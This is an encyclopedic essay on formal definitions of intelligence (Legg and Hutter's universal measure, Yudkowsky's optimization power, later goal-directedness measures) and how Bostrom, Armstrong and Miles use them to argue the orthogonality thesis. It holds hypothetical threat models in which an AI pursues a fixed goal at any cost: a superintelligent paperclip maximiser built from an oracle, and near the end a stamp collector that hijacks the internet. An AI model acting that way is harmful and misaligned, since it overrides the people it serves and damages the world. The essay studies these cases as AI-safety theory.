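# Intelligence as goal achievement: the definition behind the orthogonality thesis

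## Legg and Hutter's definition, 2005–2007

The orthogonality thesis concerns how an agent's intelligence relates to its goals, and it comes up mostly in discussions of advanced artificial intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012): intelligence and final goals "are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." This means that an agent at almost any level of intelligence "could in principle" have "more or less any final goal".

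In this literature, an agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it, whether a person, an animal or a program. An agent pursues final goals for their own sake and instrumental goals because they help achieve a final goal. One of Bostrom's examples is an AI whose only final goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. It would presumably seek steel and electricity too, but only because they help it make paperclips.

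How much the orthogonality thesis asserts depends on what "intelligence" means. If it includes good judgement about what is worth wanting, then a brilliant mind devoted to paperclips is nearly a contradiction, and the thesis fails at high levels of intelligence. If it means only skill at getting what one wants, then what someone wants cannot make them less intelligent, and a good part of the thesis seems to follow from the definition alone. Bostrom chose something close to the second meaning, roughly "the capacity for instrumental reasoning".

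That meaning was already common among AI researchers. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), an article for lay readers that had circulated in earlier versions, the Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". He wrote that there was "not yet" a solid definition that did not depend on human intelligence, because researchers could not say in general which computational procedures they wanted to call intelligent.

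Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to supply a definition of intelligence. Legg was then at the IDSIA research institute in Lugano and Hutter at the Australian National University; both later held senior research posts at Google DeepMind. Their first short account, *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (2005), already contains the sentence that later writers quote, which describes intelligence as an agent's "general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In the full-length version, *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they dropped the word "general", explained where the sentence came from and expressed it as a formula.

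### From ten definitions to one sentence

Legg and Hutter distilled the sentence from ten definitions from psychology. Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test, considered judgement, "otherwise called good sense", central to intelligence, along with the ability to adapt to circumstances. W. F. Dearborn described intelligence as the capacity to learn or to profit by experience. David Wechsler said it involved acting purposefully, thinking rationally and dealing effectively with the environment. Robert Sternberg defined it as skill in achieving whatever you want to attain in life, and added that some people want good grades while others want to play basketball or act.

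Legg and Hutter found some common ground in these definitions. Intelligence belongs to an individual who interacts with an environment, and it involves success or "profit", which implies a goal. Many of the definitions also stress learning and adaptation, which implies that the individual cannot fully know the environment in advance, so intelligence depends on performance across a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter said little about the goal itself, only that it "is not specified" and that people's goals may vary.

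This is a fair summary of Sternberg, the only one of the ten to say outright that goals differ. It fits some of the others less well, because several name a particular kind of success, such as adjusting to one's surroundings or thriving in them, and Binet's good sense might well include some idea of what to aim at. Legg and Hutter also chose these ten because they saw a similar perspective in them. They dealt separately with other kinds of definition, such as Lewis Terman's "ability to carry on abstract thinking", which in their view only shifts the problem to defining abstract thinking. So the idea of leaving the goal open came partly from the psychologists and partly from Legg and Hutter's own abstraction. They abstracted because they wanted one measure for humans, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots, and no list of human aims would serve for all of those.

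### The formula

To make the definition mathematical, Legg and Hutter needed a way to tell an agent what its goal is. Building the goal in would limit each agent to a single goal, and explaining it in words would exclude dogs, cats and most machines. They took their solution from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from trial and error, and compared it to training an animal with treats. Along with its observations, the agent receives a number called the reward, which indicates how well it is doing. The environment is everything the agent interacts with, including whatever determines the reward.

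Legg and Hutter illustrate the parts of their definition with the Two Coins Game. A player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The player is the agent, and the coins, the tossing and the payout make up the environment. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are biased, a good player notices after some rounds and changes the guess.

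The formula is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The agent, $\pi$, is a rule that gives, for any history of observations, rewards and actions, the probability of each possible next action. An environment, $\mu$, is a rule of the same kind for the next observation and reward. $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the expected total reward for $\pi$ in $\mu$. Legg and Hutter call the sum, $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the agent's universal intelligence.

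Because total reward is capped, Legg and Hutter don't have to choose how to weigh early rewards against later ones. Suppose one agent quickly settles for a reward of 0.9 per turn, while another explores for 80 turns at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 on every turn after that. The first is far ahead after 100 turns but behind after 1,000. The usual remedy is to discount future rewards at a fixed rate, but each rate would give a different measure of intelligence, and Legg and Hutter wanted a single one. With the cap, each environment's reward schedule determines how much early success counts.

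There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Each gets the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, where $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed general-purpose computer called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string almost always has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print it. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment that needs 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one that needs 20.

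The justification is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. IQ tests already rely on it. When a test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the answer marked correct is 10, although Legg and Hutter give a fourth-degree polynomial that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well, on average, in a test that gives most of the weight to simple environments.

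Legg and Hutter then checked whether the formula ranks some familiar kinds of agent sensibly. An agent that picks actions at random scores lowest, "at least among those that are not actively trying to perform badly". It collects reward where reward is easy to get but exploits no regularity, however simple. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also scores very low because it collects a lot of reward in the chess environment, which has a small weight, but is useless in every other. A very simple learning program scores higher than both because it can exploit some structure in almost any environment. It records which action followed each observation and what reward came next, then takes the action with the best record nine times in ten and a random action otherwise. Versions that remember more of the past or plan two steps ahead score higher still.

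AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined some years earlier, has the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment it might be in, weighs each by its simplicity and its fit with the history so far, and takes the action with the greatest expected future reward. No computer could run it. Its top score is more or less by construction, since Legg and Hutter derived their measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built around AIXI. They did not rank humans. They noted that the human brain is specialised for human senses, and that without experiments it is hard to say how people would compare with some learning algorithms.

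### Where the goal sits

In the informal definition, the goals seem to belong to the agent. But in the formula the environment issues the reward, so the score measures how well an agent achieves goals the tester has set. The table illustrates the difference with two environments, weighted 1/2 and 1/4. The third agent is exactly as skilled as the first, but its goal is a low reward.

| Agent | Reward in the first environment (weight 1/2) | Reward in the second environment (weight 1/4) | Score |
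|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, seeks reward | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65 |
| Acts at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375 |
| Skilled, avoids reward | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 |

The first and third agents are equally intelligent under the informal definition, because they achieve their goals equally well. Under the formula, however, the third is far less intelligent than an agent that acts at random. Yet the third agent could only do that much worse than chance in many environments by learning where the reward comes from.

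The full theory contains the same case. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe "AIXI's twin sister", an agent that minimises expected reward and so gets the lowest possible score. They point out that a very low score is as hard to achieve as a very high one, because replacing every reward $r$ by $1 - r$ turns a minimiser into a maximiser. Legg and Hutter had noticed the possibility, since they mention agents "actively trying to perform badly", but they did not pursue it.

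The informal sentence is therefore goal-neutral, in the sense that the content of an agent's final goals counts neither for nor against its intelligence. The formula is not goal-neutral in this sense, though it is neutral between tasks. $E$ contains environments that reward winning at chess and environments that reward losing, so a high scorer must be able to do almost any simple task that brings reward. In Bostrom's terms, though, these tasks are instrumental goals. AIXI has one final goal, reward, and pursues a won game or a solved puzzle only as a means to it. Legg and Hutter similarly describe the agent's goal as fixed in a narrow sense and flexible in a broad one. The orthogonality thesis says that final goals can vary, and the formula alone does not vary them, so anyone who wants to rest the thesis on this definition has to use the informal sentence.

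Legg and Hutter conceded that having the environment supply the reward was a simplification. Some critics had objected that the universe has no reason to keep anyone's total reward below 1. Legg and Hutter replied that reward is, strictly speaking, an interpretation of the state of the world, and that in humans this interpretation happens internally, as when touching something hot causes pain. But an agent with complete control over its own reward could give itself the maximum forever, which they compared to taking drugs, and the measure would become meaningless. A more accurate framework would have a goal system separate from both the agent and the environment, but treating it as part of the environment was enough for their purposes.

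Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, took up part of this. The "pragmatic general intelligence" of Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, has one set of weights for environments and another for goals. He restated the formula in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021). Without its provision for how long an agent gets to work on each goal, it comes to this:

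$$\Pi(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} \sum_{g} \nu(\mu)\, \gamma(g,\mu)\, V_{\mu,g}^{\pi}$$

A goal $g$ is now a function that assigns rewards to histories. Each environment $\mu$ has weight $\nu(\mu)$, and goal $g$ has weight $\gamma(g,\mu)$ in that environment. $V_{\mu,g}^{\pi}$ is the reward agent $\pi$ can expect when given goal $g$ in environment $\mu$. The full version also sums over time intervals, counting only those over which it makes sense to judge the goal.

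This separates the goal from the environment but doesn't make it the agent's own. Goertzel's agent receives its goals as an input, much as it receives observations, and an agent that ignores them to pursue its own goals still scores badly. The measure also weights goals unequally, because Goertzel wanted it to be closer to the intelligence of humans and practical AI systems, which are partly specialised for certain goals. If a tester sets $\gamma$ to zero for paperclip-making, skill at making paperclips doesn't affect the score. To be neutral in the way the informal sentence is, a measure has to judge each agent by its own preferences, as Eliezer Yudkowsky's optimization power (2008) does.

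### Technical objections

Nobody can calculate the score, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. Finding the shortest program for something would require knowing which programs ever halt, and no general method can determine that. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) lists this as one of the definition's two major limitations. Legg and Hutter replied that a definition is different from a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity, and they use this definition and keep improving their tests for randomness even though no finite set of tests can prove that a sequence is random. For a practical test of intelligence, Legg and Hutter suggested trying agents on a large sample of environments and replacing $K$ with a computable measure that also counts running time. Legg and Veness followed up on this suggestion in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence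 Measure* (2011). Legg and Hutter's reply seems good enough for the orthogonality thesis, which uses the concept of intelligence without requiring anybody's score.

The dependence on the reference machine is harder to dismiss. A different machine gives environments different shortest programs, and therefore different weights. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that this could change the ranking of agents, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the choice was limited to simple machines. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed how large the effect can be without such a limit. For any environment, one can design a machine on which the one-bit program "1" produces it. The machine runs forever on programs that begin with between one and $n$ zeros followed by a 1, and behaves normally only after $n + 1$ zeros.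 The chosen environment then has a weight of 1/2, and all the others together have at most $2^{-n}$, which is less than a thousandth when $n$ is 10.

Leike and Hutter went further, with Hutter criticising his own theory. They imagined an environment in which AIXI's first move leads to zero reward forever and any other leads to full reward forever. A machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight brings AIXI's score close to zero. They also proved that for any policy a computer can carry out, including "do nothing", some machine brings the policy's score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

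The choice of machine matters much less in pure prediction, because a bad choice adds only a limited number of errors. For an agent that acts, a bad choice can make it assume from the start that some untried action is disastrous, so it may never try the action and never find out whether it is. Leike and Hutter called the machines in their proofs unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory account of what a natural one would be. One proposal is to require a machine that is easy to simulate on some standard machine, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's thesis, points out that this only moves the choice to the standard machine.

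In this framework the reward comes with the environment, so the choice of reference machine also determines which goals count and how much. Hibbard's machine gives half the available weight to a single environment, and so to whatever that environment rewards. Leike and Hutter's result covers every computable policy, including those that avoid reward in most environments, so on a suitable machine the third agent in the table could score near the top.

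Critics have also objected to the preference for simplicity. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on the rest. Hibbard thought the appeal to Occam's razor misplaced. He argued that it is right to favour short programs as answers, but that the programs here are used as questions, and longer programs make harder questions. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance across many environments but rejects the razor as a basis for the mathematics.

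Giving environments equal weight does not solve the problem, however. Hibbard also worked out a finite version of the measure, in which environments never return to an earlier state and all environments of the same size have equal weight. Every agent gets the same score in that version, because an environment's past behaviour is no guide to its future behaviour, so agents can't learn anything useful from it. The measure has to give some environments more weight than others, and the dispute is over which weighting to use and who chooses it.

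The last objection is that the formula measures only behaviour. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that passes for intelligent in conversation by looking up every reply in an impossibly large table. In John Searle's Chinese room, a man who knows no Chinese produces good Chinese answers by following written rules. Both cases are meant to show that the right outputs can come from something with no real intelligence or understanding. Legg and Hutter replied that if a giant table succeeded across a huge range of environments, it would be the powerful and general machine they were after, and its inefficiency would not trouble them. Understanding, consciousness and creativity affect the score only by changing performance.

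The definition is coherent as an engineering standard, and it let Legg and Hutter avoid listing the faculties that make up intelligence. They treated reasoning, planning and the rest as possible causes of success and used the word "intelligence" only for the success itself. The drawback is that $\pi$ is only a rule from histories to actions, so the formula does not distinguish an agent that values reward for its own sake from one that collects exactly the same reward as a step towards paperclips.

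## Yudkowsky's optimization power, 2008

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a measure of optimization power in a September 2008 blog post, *Optimization*, and developed it that October in *Measuring Optimization Power*. He measured how high the actual outcome stands in the agent's own ranking of possible outcomes, whereas Legg and Hutter's formula relies on a reward from the environment.

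To calculate the score, rank all the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and count those at least as good as the one the agent achieved. Dividing that count by the total number of outcomes gives the chance that a random pick would do as well. The negative logarithm to base 2 then turns this chance into bits. If $\Omega$ is the set of outcomes, $x$ is the one achieved, and $y \succeq x$ means that the agent likes $y$ at least as much as $x$, the optimization power is

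$$OP(x) = -\log_2 \frac{|\{y \in \Omega : y \succeq x\}|}{|\Omega|}$$

Each extra bit halves the size of the target, so an optimizer with 20 bits can hit a target that covers about one in a million possible outcomes. Yudkowsky used logarithms because the chances of hitting the target at random quickly become tiny. Someone shuffling the letters of a book would need far more than a trillion tries to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

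Suppose an agent reaches its fourth-best outcome out of 1,024 equally likely ones. Four outcomes are at least that good, so the score is log₂(1024/4) = 8 bits. For an agent with the reverse ranking, the same outcome is the 1,021st best, and the score is log₂(1024/1021), or about 0.004 bits. The score is therefore undefined without a goal, and Yudkowsky used the agent's own. The second agent would also score 8 bits if it reached the outcome that the first ranks fourth from the bottom. AIXI's twin sister, which is at the very bottom of Legg and Hutter's scale, would score very well on this measure.

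Yudkowsky added that powerful optimization processes need not share a preference ordering, and that some possible minds would steer the future into "regions that are not good". This is consistent with his formula, which can be applied to any preference ordering. But the formula doesn't show that for every ordering there could be an agent that holds it and scores highly by it, which the orthogonality thesis requires.

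### Working out what an agent wants

An observer who chooses the preference ranking after seeing the outcome can make anything look optimized. If someone tosses a coin 30 times and then ranks that exact sequence of heads and tails above all others, the coin counts as having exerted 30 bits of optimization power. The economist Robin Hanson, who shared the blog with Yudkowsky, commented on the first post that any behaviour optimizes something unless the possible preferences are restricted.

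Yudkowsky's safeguard was a test of description length. If you have to send someone a full record of what a system did, it is worth first stating what the system wants and how powerful it is only if that shortens the rest of the message by more than it adds. With the 30 tosses it saves nothing, because spelling out the string the coin "wanted" takes as many bits as reporting the tosses. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, also from October 2008, gives the similar example of a lottery that "wanted" six particular numbers to win on a particular day.

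A goal must also explain behavior better than any simpler explanation does. If a coin always lands heads, saying that it has the goal of landing heads adds nothing. Goals are most useful to an observer who can predict the result but not the steps. Someone playing chess against Deep Blue can be fairly sure that it will win without knowing any of its moves in advance. Predicting where billiard balls will stop, by contrast, usually requires working out every collision. Yudkowsky told Hanson that most things we usefully call optimizers keep the same preferences for longer than we spend watching them. An observer can therefore infer the preferences from some of the evidence and test that inference on the rest.

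The length of a description depends on the language it is written in, much as Legg and Hutter's weights depend on the reference machine, but this matters less here because the task is only prediction. The test favours simple goals only as guesses about what an agent wants, so an agent could still have a goal too intricate for any observer to work out.

An observer can sometimes recognise skill without knowing the final goal. Yudkowsky imagined finding alien machinery with cables that were exceptionally good superconductors. An observer could tell that the cables solved the problem of moving electricity very well without knowing what the electricity was for.

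### Preferences that make optimization futile

Yudkowsky did describe one limit on which goals an agent can pursue. He imagined a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and whose setting nobody knows. Forcing it into the safe position removes one bit of disorder, and the second law of thermodynamics requires that bit to go somewhere else, perhaps into a photon of waste heat. This is an excellent result for anyone who cares about the switch and not the photon. But an agent with maximally disordered preferences cares about every detail of the universe, with no pattern in what it prefers. It can't move the disorder anywhere without affecting something it cares about, and Yudkowsky wrote that optimization "will prove futile". He offered this claim without proof, as a parallel to theorems about thinking in a completely disordered universe.

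Circular preferences cause a different problem. In evolution, one variant of a gene can displace a second, which displaces a third, which displaces the first. Such a cycle provides no ranking to count from, and Yudkowsky did not regard going round it as optimization.

These limits concern the structure of preferences, not whether they are wise or good. A paperclip maximizer passes both tests, since it can rank worlds by their number of paperclips and ignore waste heat. The limits do mean that there are some goals an agent could not effectively pursue, but Bostrom's "more or less any" allows for these exceptions.

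### Efficient cross-domain optimization

Yudkowsky distinguished intelligence from optimization power, defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Cross-domain" means that the agent can handle many kinds of problem, including unfamiliar ones. Deep Blue optimizes only chess positions, and bees build only hives and beavers only dams, but a person can learn to build both. "Efficient" means that the optimization power is divided by the resources used. Natural selection has produced butterflies, which human engineers cannot build, but only through billions of years of trial and error. Evolution looks stupid by this measure, because Yudkowsky thought that human engineers with its 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments would have far outdone it.

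Yudkowsky compared this definition with others in Legg's catalogue of 71. He dismissed the psychologists' definitions as "black boxes containing human parts", but picked out three from AI researchers, including Legg and Hutter's, as about as close to his own as one could get without measuring in bits. He used bits because he wanted to compare minds with different goals. A utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, has no natural scale. Adding 3 to every number or multiplying them all by 5 leaves the preferences unchanged, so one agent's average utility cannot be compared with another's. Legg and Hutter avoid this problem by giving every agent the same reward scale, while Yudkowsky avoids it by counting outcomes. His definition also penalises waste, which their formula does not, so the uncomputable AIXI can score highest on theirs.

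Dividing optimization power by resources was the weakest part of the definition, and Hanson said it made little sense. He suggested using the economist's production function, which describes how output varies with each input. Yudkowsky doubted that this would work for a whole mind, because using market prices only leaves the problem of valuing things to somebody else, and ideas and memories are not interchangeable units. But he admitted that his own division was "handwaving". For example, a mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations has the same ratio as one that achieves 80 bits with two trillion, yet he thought the second was probably much better designed. Arithmetic supports him, since blind guessing, at one guess per operation, would also reach about 40 bits in a trillion tries but would need about a trillion times as many to reach 80. Yudkowsky was willing to settle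 for a partial ordering, in which one mind is more intelligent than another if it does better with the same resources.

The current benchmark *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines intelligence as efficiency and gets a usable number by counting only one resource, actions. An AI system's score depends on how many actions it needs to solve an environment it has never seen, compared with humans. This makes different systems comparable, but the benchmark decides what counts as a solution, so the score no longer depends on the agent's own goals.

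### Wealth, search and easy goals

Hanson also objected that wealth and power let people achieve unlikely things too. Yudkowsky replied that this was why he did not treat raw bits as intelligence. Dividing by resources accounts for money, at least roughly, but it works less well for another commenter's example, in which the village idiot learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account and can then achieve more than Einstein. A brilliant AI with no way to affect the world, meanwhile, scores zero. Raw optimization power depends on an agent's circumstances as well as its abilities, which suited Yudkowsky's discussions of danger. He pointed out that an AI that wipes out humanity is just as deadly whether or not people consider it intelligent.

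Another commenter, Tim Tyler, complained that the measure ignores the number of trials, so the best algorithm is usually an exhaustive search. The question came up again when Stuart Armstrong asked in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) whether anyone had an agreed definition. The reply was that the score depends on what a system actually achieves, so a search that runs out of time or memory before it finishes has achieved nothing. This works for a whole system, including its hardware and deadline, but it doesn't give a score to an algorithm by itself.

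Bits measure how rare a success is, not how hard it is to find. One commenter compared two tasks that each require an output of 10 million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ, so only all zeros or all ones will work, and success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization. In the second, the output has to be a pleasant-sounding MP3 file. Far more files qualify, so success counts for fewer bits, although the task seems to need much more intelligence. Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy only because we see the short solution at once. Anyone trying random strings would find it harder than the second. His answer supports using bits to measure rarity, but it also implies that how impressive a success is depends on who is searching.

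The most awkward case for the orthogonality thesis is an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next toss. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* observed that this AI can never score more than about 1 bit, even if it vaporises the coin and builds a structure around the sun to help make sure the coin is gone. The score is capped because half the outcomes already satisfy the goal. Optimization power therefore depends on how demanding a goal is, although reversing the ranking in the 1,024-outcome example does not change the score. Taken literally as a measure of intelligence, it would rule out a brilliant mind with an easily satisfied goal. To allow for such a mind, a definition has to count what an agent could achieve as well as what it does achieve. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* goes furthest in this direction and leaves goals out. It measures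 "intelligence power" by how much information an agent's possible actions carry about future states of the world.

Armstrong also worried that the measure ignores the size of the gain. A solution might be ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, and an AI that found it would be nothing to fear. A ranking cannot express this because it does not show how much better one outcome is than another. It also cannot settle gambles, such as whether a likely small improvement is worth the risk of a loss. *Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* (2024) calls definitions based only on an ordering "quite limiting". Yudkowsky had partly anticipated the objection. He said that uncertain outcomes require a utility function, which makes it possible to count how many possible plans have an expected utility at least as high as the chosen one.

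### Later measures

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the plain count with a default probability distribution, which describes what would happen if the agent did nothing. The score is the negative logarithm of the default probability of an outcome at least as good as the one reached. If one of the four best of the 1,024 outcomes would have occurred half the time anyway, reaching the fourth best earns 1 bit instead of 8. Yudkowsky had mentioned such a baseline, but the new version makes it central to the measure.

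The post then describes unsuccessful attempts to include the size of the gain. One measures utilities relative to the worst outcome, then calculates what share of the default expected total comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Suppose four equally likely outcomes are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4. The best supplies half of the total above the minimum, so reaching it earns 1 bit. Adding an unimaginably bad fifth outcome with zero probability reduces the best outcome's share to about a quarter and raises the score to about 2 bits. According to the post, such an outcome can make the score arbitrarily low, but the score actually approaches the one based on ranking alone. Either way, an impossible outcome should not affect the score. A second attempt fails because doubling all the utilities doubles the score.

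Readers of the post also disputed the baseline. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and one commenter argued that finding the right default distribution is nearly the whole problem. Another objected that an observer who knew everything would never be surprised, and so would never find an optimizer. The reply was that the baseline describes what to expect if no optimizer were present, even when the observer knows there is one.

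In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) formalised the idea of inferring goals from behaviour. They measure how much better than chance one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it pursues a given goal with some degree of competence. In their example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, it scores 0.19 nats (about 0.28 bits). If it always goes towards the cheese, it scores 0.69 nats (1 bit). Rescaling the utilities does not change the score, and the method also works when the observer has only a set of candidate goals.

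A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues' measure therefore shows that a goal matters to behaviour, but not whether the agent achieves or defeats it. They noted that the score could be given a minus sign in such cases. With Yudkowsky's measure, reversing the ranking reduced the score from 8 bits to almost nothing.

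Rajcic and Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that no such measure can be objective. If there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse looking for it behaves no differently from one wandering at random. Even when the mouse eats the cheese, its goal might have been that piece, any cheese, or not being hungry. The same ambiguity affects optimization power. The agent that scored 8 bits for its fourth-best outcome would have scored only 1 if its goal had been any outcome in the top half.

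Rajcic and Søgaard also describe a method from Everitt and colleagues that first estimates what an agent is capable of, then compares its behaviour with the best it could do. This comes closer to what the orthogonality thesis requires, because it treats ability and the pursuit of a goal as separate quantities, while optimization power combines them in one score. The objection about ambiguous goals still applies to anyone inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. It is less serious for the thesis, which concerns possible agents whose goals can be stipulated.

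## How Bostrom and Miles used the definition, 2012–2018

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and he did not try to measure it. His positive case for the orthogonality thesis rests on the single observation that an agent can search intelligently for the best plan "in the service of any goal". A route planner, for example, works equally well whatever destination the driver enters.

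Bostrom allowed for a few weak constraints on which goals can go with which levels of intelligence. A very simple mind may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a system may need some intelligence before it makes sense to say it has goals. An intelligent mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might soon make itself stupid. Only the last of these constraints limits what a highly intelligent agent could want.

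*Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012), an early reply on a philosophy blog, notes that Bostrom answers objections to the claim that intelligence and goals vary independently but offers no formal defence of it. This is a fair criticism. The remark about search shows that a planner can take on different goals if it keeps its goals separate from its planning. The thesis follows only if such a planner can also be highly intelligent.

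### Hume and Parfit

One objection is that a very intelligent agent would discover moral truths, and that knowing them would change what it wants. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume offers a way out. He held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, because action also requires a desire. An agent could then believe that turning the world into paperclips is wrong and feel no pull to stop. Philosophers still dispute Hume's theory, so Bostrom described three ways in which the thesis could be true without it:

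- An agent might have desires strong enough to override anything its beliefs urge it to do.
- High intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs with it.
- Someone might build a highly intelligent system so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires.

The blog post calls the last of these arguments circular, because Bostrom makes it depend on whether someone could build the alien system to pursue "any given final goal", which is the orthogonality thesis itself. The post also doubts that other desires could override moral beliefs, on the grounds that a moral belief that motivates at all supplies a decisive reason.

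The post objects to the second suggestion on the grounds that skill at means-ends reasoning must include the ability to form accurate beliefs. But a planner needs accurate beliefs only about things that affect its plans. To predict how people will react to a theft, it has to know that they think stealing is wrong, but it doesn't obviously need to know whether they are right. This makes the second suggestion the strongest of the three, although it would fail if the general ability to reason well led to moral knowledge anyway.

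Bostrom also considered a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day, even though he knows he will mind the agony as much as anyone when Tuesday comes. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom took no side, because his argument requires only that the man could be intelligent, for example by being excellent at planning so that all his pain falls on Tuesdays.

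The blog post calls this answer "a dubious definitional game". It argues that Parfit's example works, if it works at all, because people who are very good at prediction and planning could not stay indifferent to their future Tuesday selves. The post does not explain how this skill would remove the indifference, and better forecasting would not obviously do so, since Parfit's man already predicts his Tuesdays correctly. The post also concedes that nobody can say whether an artificial agent could have such a preference until someone builds one.

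Bostrom gave the same kind of answer to anyone who believes in moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them. He said an agent might lack the faculty needed for that understanding and still be excellent at getting what it wants. He preferred the narrow meaning of "intelligence" because he wanted to predict what powerful systems would do, and a system can be powerful without meeting any standard of wisdom or decency. That is a good reason to study instrumental intelligence, but it does not show that instrumental intelligence can reach any level without the other faculties.

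He also warned in a footnote that a combination can be logically possible without being easy to build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people who worry about AI often slide from "possible" to "likely" anyway, and partly blames misleading language in the two founding papers. Bostrom thought that an AI devoted to the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one with human values, but that is a claim about engineering, separate from the claim that such an AI is possible.

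### Armstrong's case that such agents can exist

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong, who worked at the same Oxford institute as Bostrom, tried to supply the direct argument that Bostrom had left out. He would have preferred the word "efficiency" to "intelligence". He observed that people find it plausible that all rational beings would end up with the same morality, but ridiculous that all "superefficient algorithms" would end up doing the same task. The contrast shows how much the wording matters, but it would not persuade someone who thinks rationality is more than efficiency.

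Armstrong conceded that the thesis is false if taken literally. Some goals, such as the wish to be much less efficient, refer to the agent's own intelligence. Others are too unwieldy, since an agent can't function if it needs twenty years to check what its goal is. He set these aside and defended the claim that "high-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals".

Armstrong relied on AIXI for his purely theoretical argument. Anyone who can measure progress towards a goal can turn it into a reward signal, and AIXI will pursue whatever signal it receives. In an earlier draft, *General purpose intelligence*, he had concluded that the thesis "seems trivially true" at this level of abstraction. That conclusion was too hasty, because AIXI's only final goal in the strict sense is reward. But Armstrong used a looser notion, counting an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar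 outcomes from very different starting points. A system that ends up making ice cream in any circumstances has ice cream among its goals. This notion is enough for predicting what an agent will do, though it blurs the line between final and instrumental goals.

No computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong imagined asking an agent like it to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal. The agent would find the most effective machine possible for that goal. But if the critics are right, even that machine might not be very intelligent, so the thought experiment does not settle the matter.

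Armstrong's list of what a critic has to believe is more persuasive. The critic has to believe that, for some goal, no training or evolutionary pressure could ever produce a capable agent, and that a wealthy and highly motivated society would fail to build one even in a million years. This seems unlikely, given how many strange things people have already pursued with great skill. Armstrong added that most people would do almost anything at gunpoint, and that the threat does not make them less able.

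Armstrong considered the thesis trivially true for AI designs in which the utility function is a separate component, because replacing that function gives the AI a new goal without changing how it plans. Neural networks, evolved programs and humans have no such component, so he needed other arguments for them.

Armstrong's best argument for the thesis involves an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. Suppose someone connects it to an AI of human-level ability whose goal is to make paperclips. This AI asks the oracle what each of its options would lead to, then takes the one that produces the most paperclips. Together the two systems amount to a superintelligent paperclip maximiser, although the oracle itself does not have that goal. A critic therefore has to say that nobody could build the oracle, or that it would stop giving accurate answers to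 someone with the wrong goal. The definition of intelligence does not rule out either reply, so this is an argument for the thesis and not a restatement of it. Armstrong said that his arguments made the thesis more likely for agents that humans could build, but did not prove it.

### The stamp collector

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, explained the thesis to a general audience. In *Deadly Truth of General AI?*, a Computerphile video that TheTVDB dates to 17 June 2015, he described a machine whose only goal is to collect stamps. The Lifeboat Foundation's page on Nick J. Hay quotes an older version of the story, in which a stamp collector connects a device to the internet for one year. The device predicts how many stamps will result from every possible sequence of data packets it could send, then sends the sequence that produces the most. The world ends up full of stamps. The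 story also addresses the complaint that infecting the internet to get stamps seems stupid, explaining that the device does not consider whether another goal would be better and only selects the output that leads to the most stamps.

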